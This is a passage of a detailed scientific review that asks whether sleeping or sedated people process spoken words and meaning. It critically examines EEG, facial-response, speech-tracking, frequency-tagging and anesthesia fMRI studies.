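When Kouider and colleagues pooled the waking and sleeping trials for animals and objects, the readiness potential peaked at about 660 and 1,620 milliseconds after the word began. It was also significant in the sleeping trials alone, and the researchers detected no difference between sleep and wakefulness in this early part of the signal. After about two seconds, the signal reversed in waking trials, apparently because volunteers had just pressed the button and were checking their response. It did not reverse in sleep, as one would expect if the volunteers had not moved.

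Sleep in this experiment was a mixture of N1 and N2, with too few trials to analyze the two separately. N1 is a poor stage for testing what a sleeping brain can do. In 2022 Strauss, Sitt and colleagues recorded people falling asleep and described a drowsy period, from the alpha rhythm to the first spindle, in which different brain states come and go within a few seconds. People can respond in some of those states, and sleep scoring that assigns one label to each 20- or 30-second stretch can miss them. Kouider and colleagues first used a finer method designed for sleep onset, then rescored everything by the standard rules. The two methods agreed on whether a trial was sleep or wakefulness 93% of the time and gave similar results. This agreement supports the scoring, but it does not show that people in N1 were fully cut off from the words.

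In the second experiment, which addressed this problem, another 18 volunteers sorted real words from pseudowords, made-up items that follow the sound patterns of real words. They first did the task sitting upright and fully awake, then lay back and continued as they fell asleep. The researchers started the new list of 72 items only after the first spontaneous K-complex or spindle, and their analysis of sleep used only N2. Button presses now occurred on 2.3% of the sleep trials and microarousals on 0.3%, and the researchers excluded these trials.

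A readiness potential toward the correct hand still appeared, but much later. An early peak at about 1.3 seconds came mostly from waking trials, and a long, slow one, from about 3.5 seconds until the analysis ended at 8 seconds, came mostly from sleep. Kouider and colleagues suggest that the brain gathers evidence about a word more slowly in N2. The delay makes it harder to say exactly what the signal is, because it overlaps with the start of the next word on some trials and lasts much longer than hand preparation does in awake people. Still, the voltage shifted toward the correct side for items the volunteers had not sorted before, and if the items came in random order, the next word should only have added noise.

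To check for arousals that the EEG might have missed, the researchers gave these volunteers a recognition test right after the nap. The volunteers distinguished words heard while awake from new words with 81.5% accuracy. For words heard during sleep, their accuracy was 51.2%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Their average confidence was nearly the same for words heard during sleep (4.80 on a seven-point scale) and new words (4.79).

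*Implicit and Explicit Memory for Verbal Information Presented during Sleep*, a 1992 experiment in which ten people heard pairs of words during N2 or REM sleep, gives some support for using memory of the words as a test for arousal. The sleepers recalled or recognized words only in a few cases, always when an arousal immediately followed the words. If Kouider and colleagues' volunteers had often woken up just after a word, they should have remembered some of the words. An arousal of a second or two might leave no memory, though, so the test is better at excluding long arousals than short ones. Findings on confidence also differ between studies. In a nap experiment with the same kind of test (Oxford University Press, 2017), people again failed to recognize the words but rated their confidence differently for sleep words and new words.

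Both experiments used new items, which rules out learned links between particular sounds and hands. But the brain can tell a real word from a pseudoword without retrieving what the word means, by checking whether it has met that sound pattern before, much as it might recognize a person's own name. Sorting animals from objects requires some knowledge of meaning, but that experiment mixed N1 with other sleep stages, so the 2014 evidence from pure N2 came only from the task that did not require meaning.

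### Whole nights, including deep and REM sleep

In 2016 Andrillon, Kouider and three co-workers extended the animal and object task to whole nights. They recruited 23 young French speakers, of whom 18 provided usable recordings, and attached a response handle to each hand. Three lists of 72 words each had equal numbers of animals and objects, matched for number of syllables and how common they were. One list played during wakefulness, another during non-REM sleep and the third during REM sleep. The team discarded all data from N1 and every trial with signs of an arousal.

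They divided the remaining non-REM trials according to whether a slow wave, which here included K-complexes, occurred between two seconds before the word and three seconds after it. Of the trials without one, 93% came from N2. The team called the trials with one "deep" non-REM sleep, but 56% of these came from N2 and 44% from N3. The table gives the periods, in seconds after the start of the word, in which they found a significant readiness potential toward the correct hand.

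| State | New words | Words already sorted while awake |
|---|---|---|
| Wakefulness | not applicable | 0.5 to 2.0 |
| N2 or N3, no slow wave near the word | 3.0 to 3.8 | 2.2 to 2.9 |
| N2 or N3, slow wave near the word | none | none |
| REM sleep | none | 2.8 to 3.9, with a brief gap |

When the team sorted the new-word trials by conventional sleep stage instead, they found a readiness potential in N2, at 4.1 to 4.6 seconds, but none in N3. The N2 result is the best evidence that the brain can sort words by meaning in that stage, because the analysis excludes N1, participants had not practiced the words, and the categories were matched on the most obvious features of sound and familiarity.

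The words on the non-REM list may not have stayed new, because each played about 25 times over the night, and a sleeper who woke for a moment could have heard one consciously and sorted it. That word would then have had a learned link to a response when the person fell back asleep. The team therefore repeated the analysis without any word that had ever coincided with an arousal, even one shorter than three seconds. The effect remained, at 2.8 to 3.3 seconds, though the statistical evidence was weaker (p = 0.043). The preparation also faded over the night and was significant only in the first third. The design cannot distinguish whether the brain became less responsive later in the night or stopped responding to words it had heard many times.

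In REM sleep, by contrast, the brain prepared the correct hand for words the person had sorted while awake, but not for new ones. Too little data is unlikely to explain this difference, since the analysis of new words used an average of 186 trials per person. Andrillon's team suggest that the brain in REM sleep did not access the meaning of new words but could still use links between familiar words and hands. If they are right, the preparation in REM sleep is not evidence of sorting by meaning. Practice while awake made a similar difference in the local-global test.

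But the experimenters had not planned to play practiced words in REM sleep. They did so mainly when they were unsure of the sleeper's state, when the sleeper was moving between stages, or when they were busy with the second volunteer of the night. The practiced words may therefore have fallen in less stable stretches of REM sleep, when the brain was more responsive for other reasons. Later, two scorers who did not know which list was playing confirmed that these trials were REM sleep, and the average responses and frequency content of the EEG were nearly identical for the two lists. A large difference in sleep depth is therefore unlikely, though an experiment that mixed the two kinds of word at random would be more convincing.

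Words played during non-REM sleep did not cause arousal of the usual kind, since alpha and faster beta activity, which would have indicated waking, did not increase. Slow-wave and spindle activity first rose after a word and then, from about two seconds, fell below its earlier level. The fall came at the same time as the readiness potential and was strongest over the same central electrodes. Andrillon's team consider it possible that a small area of motor or sensory cortex moved closer to wakefulness while the rest of the brain slept, and scalp EEG cannot rule this out.

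### EEG complexity before and during preparation

Even within one stage of sleep, the brain was more likely to prepare a response at some times than at others. Andrillon's team tried to predict these times from the complexity of the EEG. They turned the signal from each electrode into ones and zeros, depending on whether its strength was above or below average, and measured how far the resulting string could be compressed. The more repetitive a string is, the further it can be compressed and the lower its complexity. Slow waves have low complexity because large parts of the cortex do the same thing at the same time, which makes the signal repetitive.

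Complexity before a word was highest in wakefulness and lowest in non-REM trials with slow waves. It was intermediate in REM sleep and in non-REM trials without slow waves, with REM sleep closer to wakefulness. In non-REM trials without slow waves, higher complexity was correlated with a larger readiness potential (r = 0.13). In REM sleep, the correlation was reversed (r = −0.23).

These correlations are small, and their reported p-values, as low as 5 × 10⁻²⁴, greatly overstate the certainty. A single trial is too noisy to yield a readiness potential, so the team calculated each value from a window of 60 left-hand and 60 right-hand trials, then moved the window forward by one trial for the next value. Neighboring values therefore share almost all their data, but the team treated more than a thousand of them as independent observations. A comparison by person avoids this flaw and gives a result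 in the same direction for REM sleep. Complexity was lower in the periods with practiced words, when preparation occurred, than in the periods with new words. But those periods may have differed for the reasons already given.

Andrillon's team propose that in REM sleep the brain's own activity, including dreams, competes with sounds from outside. If so, more complex activity would mean a more absorbing dream, leaving less capacity to process the word. They did not compare the EEG with dream reports, so this remains a guess.

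### Answering with a smile or a frown

A readiness potential is an average, so it cannot show which words the sleeping brain sorted. To get answers to individual words, Türker and colleagues asked people to respond with their facial muscles, which relax less during sleep than limb muscles do. Some of the same researchers had earlier put questions to lucid dreamers, who answered with facial signals. Lucid dreamers know they are dreaming and can be partly connected to the room.

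The researchers tested 21 healthy volunteers and 27 people with narcolepsy, a disorder that causes severe daytime sleepiness and rapid entry into REM sleep. Twenty-one of those with narcolepsy often had lucid dreams. The healthy volunteers took one 100-minute nap after sleeping about 30% less than usual the night before, while the people with narcolepsy took five 20-minute naps in a day. Every other minute, participants heard a word or pseudoword about every ten seconds. They answered with three short frowns for one kind and three smiles for the other, and which expression went with which kind varied between people. A scorer who didn't know the sleep stage or whether a sound had played looked for at least two muscle contractions in a row, to exclude single twitches.

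The minutes without sounds show how often such contractions occur by chance. Each pair of percentages in the table gives the response rate with sounds, then without them. Accuracy is the median across people who responded at least three times, and guessing would give 50%.

| State | Healthy: responses | Healthy: accuracy | Narcolepsy: responses | Narcolepsy: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wakefulness | 78.8% / 1.5% | 94.2% | 86.1% / 2.1% | 87.9% |
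| N1 | 22.2% / 1.5% | 83.3% | 64.2% / 1.7% | 84.1% |
| N2 | 4.7% / 1.9% | 84.5% | 20.3% / 2.2% | 71.8% |
| N3 | 0.2% / 0.9% | no figure | 5.7% / 2.4% | no figure |
| REM, not lucid | 6.5% / 2.2% | too few responses | 34.2% / 1.4% | 73.4% |
| REM, lucid | none reported | none reported | 52.7% / 6.0% | 65% |

Healthy people in N2 failed to respond to about 95% of the sounds, and roughly two-fifths of their responses would be expected even without any sounds. Only ten of them responded often enough for their accuracy to be measured, and someone with three responses can only score 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. The accuracy of 84.5% is well above guessing, but it describes a few responses from about half the group. The results from people with narcolepsy are based on far more data, but their sleep is less stable, and they may have learned to stay alert to their surroundings because they fall asleep in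 unsuitable places.

Each item played only once in the experiment, so learned links between sounds and muscles cannot explain the accuracy. As in Kouider and colleagues' second experiment, the task requires the brain to recognize a word but not necessarily to understand it.

Xia, Hu and colleagues (2026), a group that includes several of the original researchers, reanalyzed these data in *How sleeping minds decide*. They dispute that the responses in N2 and ordinary REM sleep were decisions about words. They used a drift diffusion model, which treats a decision as a gradual build-up of evidence toward one of two answers. The model uses the speed and accuracy of responses to estimate how fast evidence builds up, how much a person needs before answering, and how much time goes to hearing the word and moving the muscles.

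In N1, both groups handled real words about as well as when awake, but did worse on pseudowords. Healthy volunteers classified an estimated 94.6% of words and 75.8% of pseudowords correctly. Xia and colleagues argue that undetected wakefulness would have helped with both. This argument is only partly convincing, because drowsiness might well impair the harder judgment first. A growing tendency to answer "word" when in doubt would also raise accuracy on words and lower it on pseudowords, and the model did not allow for this tendency to change between stages.

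In lucid REM sleep, evidence built up more slowly than in wakefulness, and people needed more of it before answering. In N2 and ordinary REM sleep, the modeling showed no difference between words and pseudowords in accuracy, speed or any stage of the decision. Xia and colleagues conclude that the responses lacked the signs of a real decision and may have come from automatic movements or priming, but they acknowledge that there were too few trials to tell whether the effect was absent or just weak.

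The conclusion does not follow, because people can sort words and pseudowords correctly without performing differently on the two. Someone who gets 80% of each right has plainly told them apart. In the same analysis, healthy people who were wide awake scored 93.3% on words and 94.2% on pseudowords, with no reliable difference in how fast evidence built up or how much of it they needed. The same reasoning would imply that they were not making decisions about words either. Automatic movements unrelated to the kind of item would be right only half the time. Türker and colleagues had also reported slower responses to pseudowords than to words in each stage they tested, as in wakefulness, but the reanalysis did not confirm this for N2 or ordinary REM sleep. The above-chance accuracy is the stronger evidence, and it still needs an explanation.

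### Were the people who responded still asleep?

Visible responses make the arousal problem worse, since people often move when they wake up. Türker and colleagues excluded every trial with a micro-arousal, but they defined one as at least three seconds of alpha activity, so they did not exclude the shorter arousals that Kouider and colleagues had removed. They therefore examined the trials with responses more closely. Alpha power was lower and slow delta power higher than in wakefulness, both before and after the sound. Alpha and beta activity increased from about 700 milliseconds before the movement, but mainly at the front of the head, whereas an ordinary micro-arousal appears mostly at the back. This increase also coincided with a slow voltage shift that normally precedes a voluntary movement.

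This makes a brief awakening of the whole brain unlikely. Part of the brain could still wake up long enough to process the word, which the researchers call a "local wake" event. The disagreement is then partly about definitions, because the standard rules for scoring sleep assume that the whole brain is in one state.

EEG activity in the second before each sound partly predicted whether people would respond. In sleep without lucid dreams, fast activity and complexity were higher before sounds that people answered, and delta activity was lower. Türker and colleagues trained a classifier to predict responses from nine EEG measures taken in that second. They measured its balanced accuracy, which is the average of its success rates for answered and unanswered sounds, so guessing would score 50%. For people with narcolepsy, the classifier scored above 60% in every stage and reached 67% in REM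 sleep.

The classifier's inputs also included each person's identity, so some of this success may have come from learning who tended to respond. A test that avoided this problem trained the classifier on N2 data only from people with narcolepsy, then applied it to the healthy volunteers. It scored 58%, better than chance but far from reliable. The score rose to 61% when only correct responses counted and fell to chance when only incorrect responses counted. This suggests that the measures reflect how well the brain could process the word, not just how easily the face could move, although there were also fewer incorrect responses to learn from.

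The findings agree with those of Andrillon's team for N2 but contradict them for REM sleep, where people with narcolepsy responded more when complexity was higher. The narcolepsy experiment measured overt responses to single words during naps, while Andrillon's team measured hidden preparation averaged over long stretches of the night in healthy people. The two also used different measures of complexity. The statistical evidence for the REM correlation in the full-night study is weak, so there may be no real conflict.

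The two methods also sample different moments. Kouider and colleagues and Andrillon's team excluded every sleep trial with a button press and found preparation in the rest. Türker and colleagues found their evidence in the trials with movement, which tended to follow a second of more wakelike EEG. Accurate smiles and frowns in N2 show that a sleeper can sometimes complete the whole task, but they are little evidence of what the brain did with the 95% of sounds that healthy sleepers did not respond to.

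After each nap, the researchers asked people what had been going through their minds and whether they had heard or answered any sounds. None of the healthy volunteers reported having done the task while asleep. People with narcolepsy reported lucid dreams in 33 of 134 naps. Among naps with at least one response during sleep, the people with narcolepsy remembered doing the task after 75.8% of naps with lucid dreams and 15.5% of the others.

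Türker and colleagues nevertheless suspect that people were conscious of the words they answered in N2 and ordinary REM sleep, and then forgot them. They point out that frowning at pseudowords is too unusual to become automatic after ten minutes of training, and that responses took well over a second, much longer than typical unconscious reactions. The slowness is weak evidence, because the hidden hand preparation in sleep was even slower, and volunteers in that experiment could not recognize the words afterward. The argument from training is stronger. Kouider and colleagues based their method on the idea that practice makes a task automatic, and ten trials with an unfamiliar facial code provide much less practice than sorting repeated lists of words by hand.

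## Following continuous speech during sleep

Word-sorting experiments leave several seconds between words. Ordinary speech has no such gaps, so a listener has to pick out the words and combine them while new ones arrive, sometimes with a second voice in the background. Averaging the EEG after each word works poorly for continuous speech because the response to one word is still going on when the next begins. Researchers instead compare minutes of EEG with the changing sound of the voice.

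### Reconstructing speech from the EEG

The loudness of a voice rises and falls several times a second, roughly in time with the syllables. This loudness contour is called the speech envelope, and activity in the auditory cortex follows it. In stimulus reconstruction, a computer estimates the envelope from the EEG alone. If the estimate reliably resembles the real envelope, the brain must have been following the voice.

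The computer first needs training data from a person listening to a voice with a known envelope. It uses them to fit a linear filter, which multiplies each EEG measurement by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

ŝ(t) = Σ g(τ, n) × r(t + τ, n)

Here ŝ(t) is the estimated loudness at time t, and r(t + τ, n) is the signal at electrode n after a delay of τ. The filter has a separate weight, g(τ, n), for each pair of electrode and delay, and the sum covers all of them. The filter uses EEG recorded after time t because the brain takes a fraction of a second to respond to a sound.

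A standard way to choose the weights is ridge regression, the method behind *The Multivariate Temporal Response Function (mTRF) Toolbox*, a software package for this kind of analysis:

g = (RᵀR + λI)⁻¹ Rᵀs

- s is the real envelope during training, with one loudness value for each moment.
- R is a table of the EEG data, with a row for each moment and a column for each combination of electrode and delay. Rᵀ is the same table with rows and columns swapped.
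- g is the resulting list of weights, one for each column of R.
- λ is a penalty of zero or more, which the researcher sets.
- I is the identity matrix, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.
- The exponent −1 means the inverse of the matrix in parentheses.

These weights minimize the squared error of the estimate plus a penalty, which is λ times the sum of the squared weights. Without the penalty, the filter may fit chance features of the training recording. *Prediction of Speech Intelligibility by Means of EEG Responses to Sentences* describes this risk as greatest when the data are noisy. With 64 electrodes and delays of up to half a second in steps of 10 milliseconds, the filter has 3,264 weights, and having so many makes this kind of fitting more likely.

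An invented example with two weights shows what the penalty does. Suppose two neighboring electrodes record almost the same signal, so that RᵀR has 10s on its diagonal and 9s elsewhere, and Rᵀs is (10, 8). With λ = 0, the weights are 1.47 and −0.53, so the filter subtracts one signal from the other, which magnifies the noise in the small difference between them. With λ = 5, the weights become 0.54 and 0.21, and the filter adds the two signals.

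In the test phase, the person hears two voices at once, one in each ear. The trained filter produces a single estimated envelope, and the researchers correlate it with the real envelope of each voice. The numbers below are also invented.

| Moment | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Correlation with the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate from the EEG | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 0 | |
| First voice | 2 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 0.6 |
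| Second voice | 2 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 0.1 |

The estimate matches the first voice better, so the brain was probably following that voice more closely. We could learn much less from a match with a single voice. *Phase Property of Envelope-Tracking EEG Response Is Preserved in Patients* reports envelope tracking with normal timing in some patients with disorders of consciousness and attributes it to an automatic process, so tracking a voice does not show that the brain has understood it. Evidence about meaning has to come from a difference in how closely the brain tracks two voices that differ in meaning but otherwise sound alike.

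### A story against grammatical nonsense

Legendre, Andrillon and colleagues (2019), in *Sleepers Track Informative Speech in a Multitalker Environment*, made nonsense versions of 80 French texts from news reports, tales, Wikipedia and film monologues. They kept the grammatical words and replaced the content words, such as nouns and verbs, with made-up ones. They called these versions Jabberwocky, after Lewis Carroll's poem, and an English example begins "The blicker flomps the dax". A speech synthesizer read the original and nonsense versions, and the researchers matched them for length, intonation and sound energy.

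The analysis covered 24 volunteers who napped in the afternoon after a short night. During training, they stayed awake and heard six meaningful and six nonsense stories, one at a time in both ears, for about 15 minutes in total. The correlation between the estimated and real envelopes averaged 0.08 for both kinds of story, so there was no sign that the filter itself favored meaningful speech. The correlation was weak, with less than 1% of the variance shared, but it was reliably above zero.

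The volunteers then heard pairs of stories, each lasting a little over a minute, with a meaningful story in one ear and an unrelated nonsense story in the other. One voice was high and the other low, and the computer assigned voices and ears at random for each pair. The volunteers were told to follow the meaningful story, first while staying awake and later while lying back and letting themselves fall asleep. The stories played during sleep were new. All 24 people reached N2, 16 reached N3 and none reached REM sleep.

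The estimated envelope matched the meaningful story better than the nonsense 60.6% of the time in wakefulness and 52.4% of the time in N2 and N3 combined. Chance would give 50%. The preference in sleep came from N2, where it was barely significant over whole stories (p = 0.049), and was absent in N3. The difference between the two stages was significant, even when the researchers equalized the amount of data.

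The preference was much clearer in the first 30 seconds of each pair (p = 0.002 in N2) and then disappeared, whereas in awake listeners it lasted throughout. Legendre and colleagues suggest that the sleeping brain cannot track a message for long or gets used to it. Alternatively, the new voices, which started after 4 to 6 seconds of silence, may have briefly made the sleeper more alert.

In N3, the envelope of the nonsense story could still be recovered from the EEG, but that of the meaningful story could not. If slow waves had merely added noise to the EEG, both should have been harder to recover. Legendre and colleagues propose that the sleeping brain actively suppresses meaningful speech in N3, and they found that the brain tracked this speech least closely around slow waves. The evidence is thin because it comes from 16 people with only a few minutes of deep sleep each. Slow waves also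 come in trains, which makes it hard to link a change in tracking to any one of them.

In N2, neither voice was recoverable during a K-complex, but the preference for the meaningful story was strong from about 5 to 10 seconds afterward. Both voices remained recoverable during a spindle, but the preference was present only before the spindle, not during or after it.

After waking, the volunteers correctly answered 24.4% of the questions about stories played while they slept, about what guessing among four options would produce. They scored 46.8% on stories they had heard while awake.

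### What the sleeping brain has to distinguish

To favor the meaningful story, the brain has to separate the two voices and detect a difference between them. The pitch of each voice and the ear it played in were random, and both stories had the same kinds of grammatical words and sentence structures. The main remaining difference was that one voice used real content words. So the sleeping brain must have registered, within about half a minute, which voice used more familiar words.

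The brain did not need to know what those words meant or follow the plot. Recognizing familiar sound patterns would be enough, as in the tasks that asked people to sort words from pseudowords. A better test of meaning would play a story alongside the same words in random order. Both voices would then contain equally familiar words, so the brain would have to process how the words fit together to favor the story.

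The instruction to follow the meaningful story also complicates the result. Legendre and colleagues tested its effect in a separate experiment, in which they asked 22 awake people to follow either story.

| Instruction | Match with meaningful story | Match with nonsense |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the meaningful story | 0.062 | 0.023 |
| Follow the nonsense | 0.029 | 0.052 |

Following a voice raised its correlation by about 0.031 on average, whereas being meaningful raised it by only about 0.008. Most of the waking preference in the main experiment was therefore probably due to the instruction, and the same could be true in sleep. But a sleeper's brain cannot apply the instruction to a new pair of stories without first detecting which one is meaningful, unless the person was awake when the pair started, picked the meaningful voice, and kept following its pitch while falling asleep.

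The method also provides little information about individuals. In *Neural Speech Tracking during Selective Attention*, a study of awake people, fewer than half of the participants showed a reliable preference for the voice they were supposed to follow, although the group as a whole did. The much smaller effect in sleep may likewise come from a minority of sleepers or moments.

### Speech and eye movements in REM sleep

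Several of the same researchers repeated the experiment in morning naps, when REM sleep is more likely. In *Sleepers Selectively Suppress Informative Inputs during Rapid Eye Movements*, Koroma, Lacaux and colleagues (2020) recruited 42 people, 18 of whom had enough REM sleep to analyze. They discarded every pair of stories during which the person's state changed. This largely removes the concern about people who chose a voice before falling asleep.

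The preference for meaningful speech appeared again in light non-REM sleep, and also in REM sleep, where it was weaker than in wakefulness. This replication strengthens the 2019 result considerably, though it used the same recordings and the same instruction. The REM finding does not necessarily conflict with the full-night study in which sleepers in REM prepared no hand response to new words. That task required the brain to sort each word by category, while a preference for one voice requires only that some of its words be familiar.

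REM sleep alternates between tonic periods, when the eyes are mostly still, and phasic periods, when they move in bursts. Koroma and colleagues found the preference for the meaningful story in tonic but not phasic REM sleep, though only eight people provided enough phasic data. Across story pairs, sleepers tracked the meaningful story less well when they made more eye movements, but eye movements had no detectable effect on how well they tracked the nonsense.

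Around isolated eye movements, the brain instead tracked the nonsense better than the meaningful story. This reversal lasted from about 2.6 seconds before the movement began until 1.5 seconds after it. Each measurement covered a four-second stretch, so these times could be off by up to about two seconds.

Eye movements produce voltages that can contaminate the EEG. Koroma and colleagues removed these voltages with a statistical method that separates mixed signals, and they found similar results without this step. Contamination should also have disrupted the tracking of both voices, so it is unlikely to explain the results.

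Koroma and colleagues interpret the reversal as "informational gating", a competition between outside sounds and the brain's own activity, including dreams. They think meaningful speech is more likely than nonsense to interfere with a dream, so the brain suppresses it when dreaming is most intense. This would fit the finding that outside sounds seldom enter dreams. In *The dreaming brain tunes out the outside world*, an announcement from the French national research center CNRS, the team adds that the suppression may protect a phase of sleep that matters for emotional balance and learning.

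The link to dreaming is indirect, because the experiment used eye movements as a proxy for dreams and did not compare tracking with dream reports. People report dreams after most awakenings from REM sleep, and tonic periods made up roughly 80% of the REM sleep in this experiment, so many tonic periods must have contained dreams. The brain still favored meaningful speech during these periods. If dreams do suppress the processing of speech, their intensity or content must matter, not just their presence.

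It is also unclear what the brain was suppressing. The volunteers had been told to follow the meaningful story, so the brain might suppress whichever voice a person intends to follow. Koroma and colleagues acknowledge that the result might change if people tried to follow the nonsense instead.

### Frequency tagging

The experiments with competing voices measure how closely the brain follows loudness, so they provide only indirect evidence of how it processes the words. Frequency tagging tests more directly whether the brain groups syllables into words, phrases and sentences. Experimenters make every syllable the same length and arrange the speech so that each larger unit also recurs at a fixed rate. They then look for brain activity at those rates in the EEG.

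*Overt and implicit prosody contribute to neurophysiological responses* describes the original demonstration by Ding and colleagues, in which listeners heard sentences of four one-syllable words, each lasting 250 milliseconds. Their brain activity peaked at 4 Hz, the syllable rate, and at 2 Hz and 1 Hz, the phrase and sentence rates. When English speakers listened to Mandarin, only the 4 Hz peak appeared. The sound had no rhythm at the two slower rates, so those peaks had to come from the listeners' knowledge of the language. *Characterizing Neural Entrainment to Hierarchical Linguistic Units using Electroencephalography (EEG)* showed that the method also works with scalp EEG. People with a stronger response at the sentence rate were better at noticing random words inserted among the sentences.

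In *Sleep Disrupts High-Level Speech Parsing*, Makov and colleagues (2017) used this method with high-density EEG to compare responses to intelligible, scrambled and foreign speech during wakefulness, non-REM sleep and REM sleep. The rates in the table come from the same research group's Hebrew materials, in which two syllables form a word, two words a phrase and two phrases a sentence. The last two columns show the 2017 study's results for intelligible speech.

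| Unit | Length | Rate | Followed when awake | Followed in non-REM or REM sleep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syllable | 0.25 seconds | 4 Hz | yes | yes |
| Word | 0.5 seconds | 2 Hz | yes | not detected |
| Phrase | 1 second | 1 Hz | yes | not detected |
| Sentence | 2 seconds | 0.5 Hz | yes | not detected |

The sleeping brain followed the sound of speech about as well as the waking brain did, whether or not the speech was intelligible. Its response showed no sign that it had grouped the syllables into larger units.

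Experiments with tones had similar results. *Lack of frequency-tagged magnetic responses suggests statistical regularities remain undetected* reports that the brain in non-REM sleep did not detect recurring groups of three tones. *Selective preservation of prediction related signals in human sleep* (2025) reports that the brain still responded to the features of individual tones in N1 and N2, but tracked the statistical relations between tones only in wakefulness. These sequences were new to the listeners, so the failures are consistent with the earlier evidence that sleepers have trouble learning new rules. Makov and colleagues' result is more striking because their listeners had known the language for years.

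### Can the brain favor meaningful speech without building phrases?

In principle, the sleeping brain can tell the story from the nonsense by recognizing familiar words, without grouping them into phrases. Xia and colleagues similarly propose, based on the word-sorting task in N1, that the sleeping brain devotes its limited resources preferentially to meaningful stimuli. However, word familiarity does not fully resolve the conflict, because Makov and colleagues found no response at the rate of single words either.

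The response at the word rate may be missing during sleep because the brain recognizes only some of the words. Frequency tagging depends on a response that repeats at regular intervals. If, hypothetically, the brain registered one word in four at random, the regular part of its response would be a quarter as large as if it registered every word. Power at the word rate, which depends on the square of that size, would fall to one-sixteenth. Responses that arrive at irregular delays would weaken the peak further. In the experiments with competing voices, a few recognized words might be enough to shift the brain's response toward one voice for several seconds.

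Even in awake people, a missing peak is weak evidence that the brain did not process the speech at that level. In *Linguistic processing of task-irrelevant speech at a cocktail party*, awake listeners followed one voice and ignored another that contained tagged speech. The tagged speech produced a peak at the phrase rate but none at the word rate, although phrases consist of words. The same paper notes that peaks at 0.5 Hz are hard to detect because brain recordings contain more background activity at low frequencies.

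Sleep makes this problem worse. Slow waves occur at about 0.5 to 2 Hz, the same range as the word, phrase and sentence rates in the table, while the syllable rate is higher. Slow waves could therefore hide the peaks for words, phrases and sentences but not the peak for syllables, at least in deeper non-REM sleep. This explanation is less convincing for REM sleep, where those peaks were also missing even though there are few slow waves.

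*Eye activity tracks task-relevant structures during speech and auditory sequence perception* found that the eyes of awake listeners also follow the structure of tagged speech. Some of the waking signal near the front of the head may therefore come from the eyes rather than the brain, which could exaggerate the contrast with sleep.

The two methods also rely on different EEG frequencies. *Phase-locking of Neural Activity to the Envelope of Speech* (Mohammadi, Graversen and colleagues, 2023) links tracking at 4 to 8 Hz mostly to sounds such as syllables, and tracking at 1 to 4 Hz to words and word sequences. Legendre and colleagues used activity between 2 and 8 Hz, so their measure excluded the phrase and sentence rates in the table. It could detect that the brain was following one voice more closely, but it was poorly suited to detecting whether the brain grouped words into phrases.

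Prosody, the melody and rhythm of speech, could also contribute. The meaningful and nonsense stories had matching intonation, so prosody alone cannot explain why the brain preferred one of them. It could still have helped the sleeping brain find word boundaries. The speech used in frequency tagging lacks these cues because its syllables are equally long and its pitch is flat. *Overt and implicit prosody contribute to neurophysiological responses* presents evidence that, in awake listeners, some of the frequency-tagging response that researchers had credited to grammar comes from prosody, including the rhythm that listeners imagine when the speech has none. A sleeping brain might lose part of the peak because it stops supplying that rhythm.

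Prior attention is probably the weakest explanation for the difference between the two results. The instruction may explain why the brain amplified the meaningful voice, but the brain still had to identify that voice in each new pair. Competition between voices matters more. When awake listeners heard one story at a time, they tracked meaningful speech and nonsense equally well, and Makov and colleagues likewise found that tracking of the sound did not depend on intelligibility.

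Brain imaging suggests that sleep weakens higher levels of language processing more than lower ones. Wilf, Ramot and colleagues (2016), in *Diminished Auditory Responses during NREM Sleep Correlate with the Hierarchy of Language*, scanned ten people with functional MRI while playing scrambled sounds, sentences of meaningless words and comprehensible sentences. In non-REM sleep, activity in the auditory part of the thalamus was similar to that in wakefulness, but it was lower in the primary auditory cortex and reduced most in higher language areas. With this partial loss, the brain could still recognize enough words to favor a voice, but too few to respond regularly to every word or phrase.

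A master's thesis that used natural speech most directly challenges Makov and colleagues' conclusion. In *Understanding Neural Signals related to Speech Processing in Humans During Sleep*, Harimohan (2021) analyzed the EEG of people who heard an audiobook of a J. D. Salinger story while napping or lying awake. He used forward regression to estimate how the EEG responds to three features of the speech: the loudness envelope, the starts of words, and how unrelated each word was to the words before it. All three produced responses in sleep that were later than those in wakefulness but otherwise statistically similar, and the response to unrelated words resembled an N400.

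If this result holds up, the sleeping brain can find words in natural speech and relate their meanings to what came before. But the sleepers and the awake listeners were different people, and the lack of a significant difference between the groups does not show that their responses were equal. Each unrelatedness score is also assigned to the start of a word, where loudness often rises, so a response to word onsets could be mistaken for a response to meaning. Even a real response to related words would not require the brain to combine words into phrases, since it could link "doctor" with "nurse" without working out who did what to whom.

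## Speech and meaning under sedation and general anesthesia

Sleepers change sleep stages or wake up on their own, so experimenters have little control over how deeply a listener is asleep. They can raise the dose of an anesthetic in steps, hold it steady, and see which responses to speech disappear first. Some anesthesia experiments take place around surgery, when researchers can record from inside the brain.

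The depth of anesthesia varies widely between studies, from volunteers who could still hold a slow conversation to patients undergoing brain surgery. Several studies report the bispectral index (BIS), which a monitor calculates from forehead EEG. It runs from 0 (completely comatose) to 100 (fully awake), and surgical teams usually aim for 40 to 60.

### Ambiguous sentences in the scanner

In *Dissociating speech perception and comprehension at reduced levels of awareness*, Davis, Coleman and colleagues (2007) used functional MRI to scan volunteers while they were awake, lightly sedated and deeply sedated with propofol. Volunteers responded slowly to conversation under light sedation. Under deep sedation they did not respond to it, but a loud command could still rouse them, so the sedation was lighter than general anesthesia.

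The volunteers heard ordinary sentences, unintelligible noise with the loudness contour of speech, and sentences containing ambiguous words. In a sentence about dates and pears in a fruit bowl, for example, a listener has to work out that "dates" means the fruit, not calendar days. Subtracting the response to noise from the response to sentences leaves the brain's processing of speech beyond following its loudness, from recognizing consonants to understanding the sentence. Subtracting the response to ordinary sentences from the response to ambiguous ones is a narrower test, because both are real speech and the extra activity should come from choosing a meaning.

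Both temporal lobes responded more to sentences than to noise whether people were awake, lightly sedated, or deeply sedated. Prefrontal and premotor areas did so only when people were awake or lightly sedated. Ambiguous sentences produced extra activity in the lower frontal and back temporal areas when people were awake, but not under light or deep sedation.

The surviving temporal response does not require understanding, because the sounds of speech differ from noise in many ways. Lightly sedated volunteers lost the extra response to ambiguous words but could still take part in a conversation, so they must have understood some of what people said to them. They may have settled on the more common meaning of an ambiguous word without weighing the alternatives, or the extra activity may have become too weak to detect. Davis and colleagues concluded that sedation seriously impaired comprehension,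 which is reasonable if it means that some comprehension remained. The volunteers also recognized fewer of the sentences afterward.

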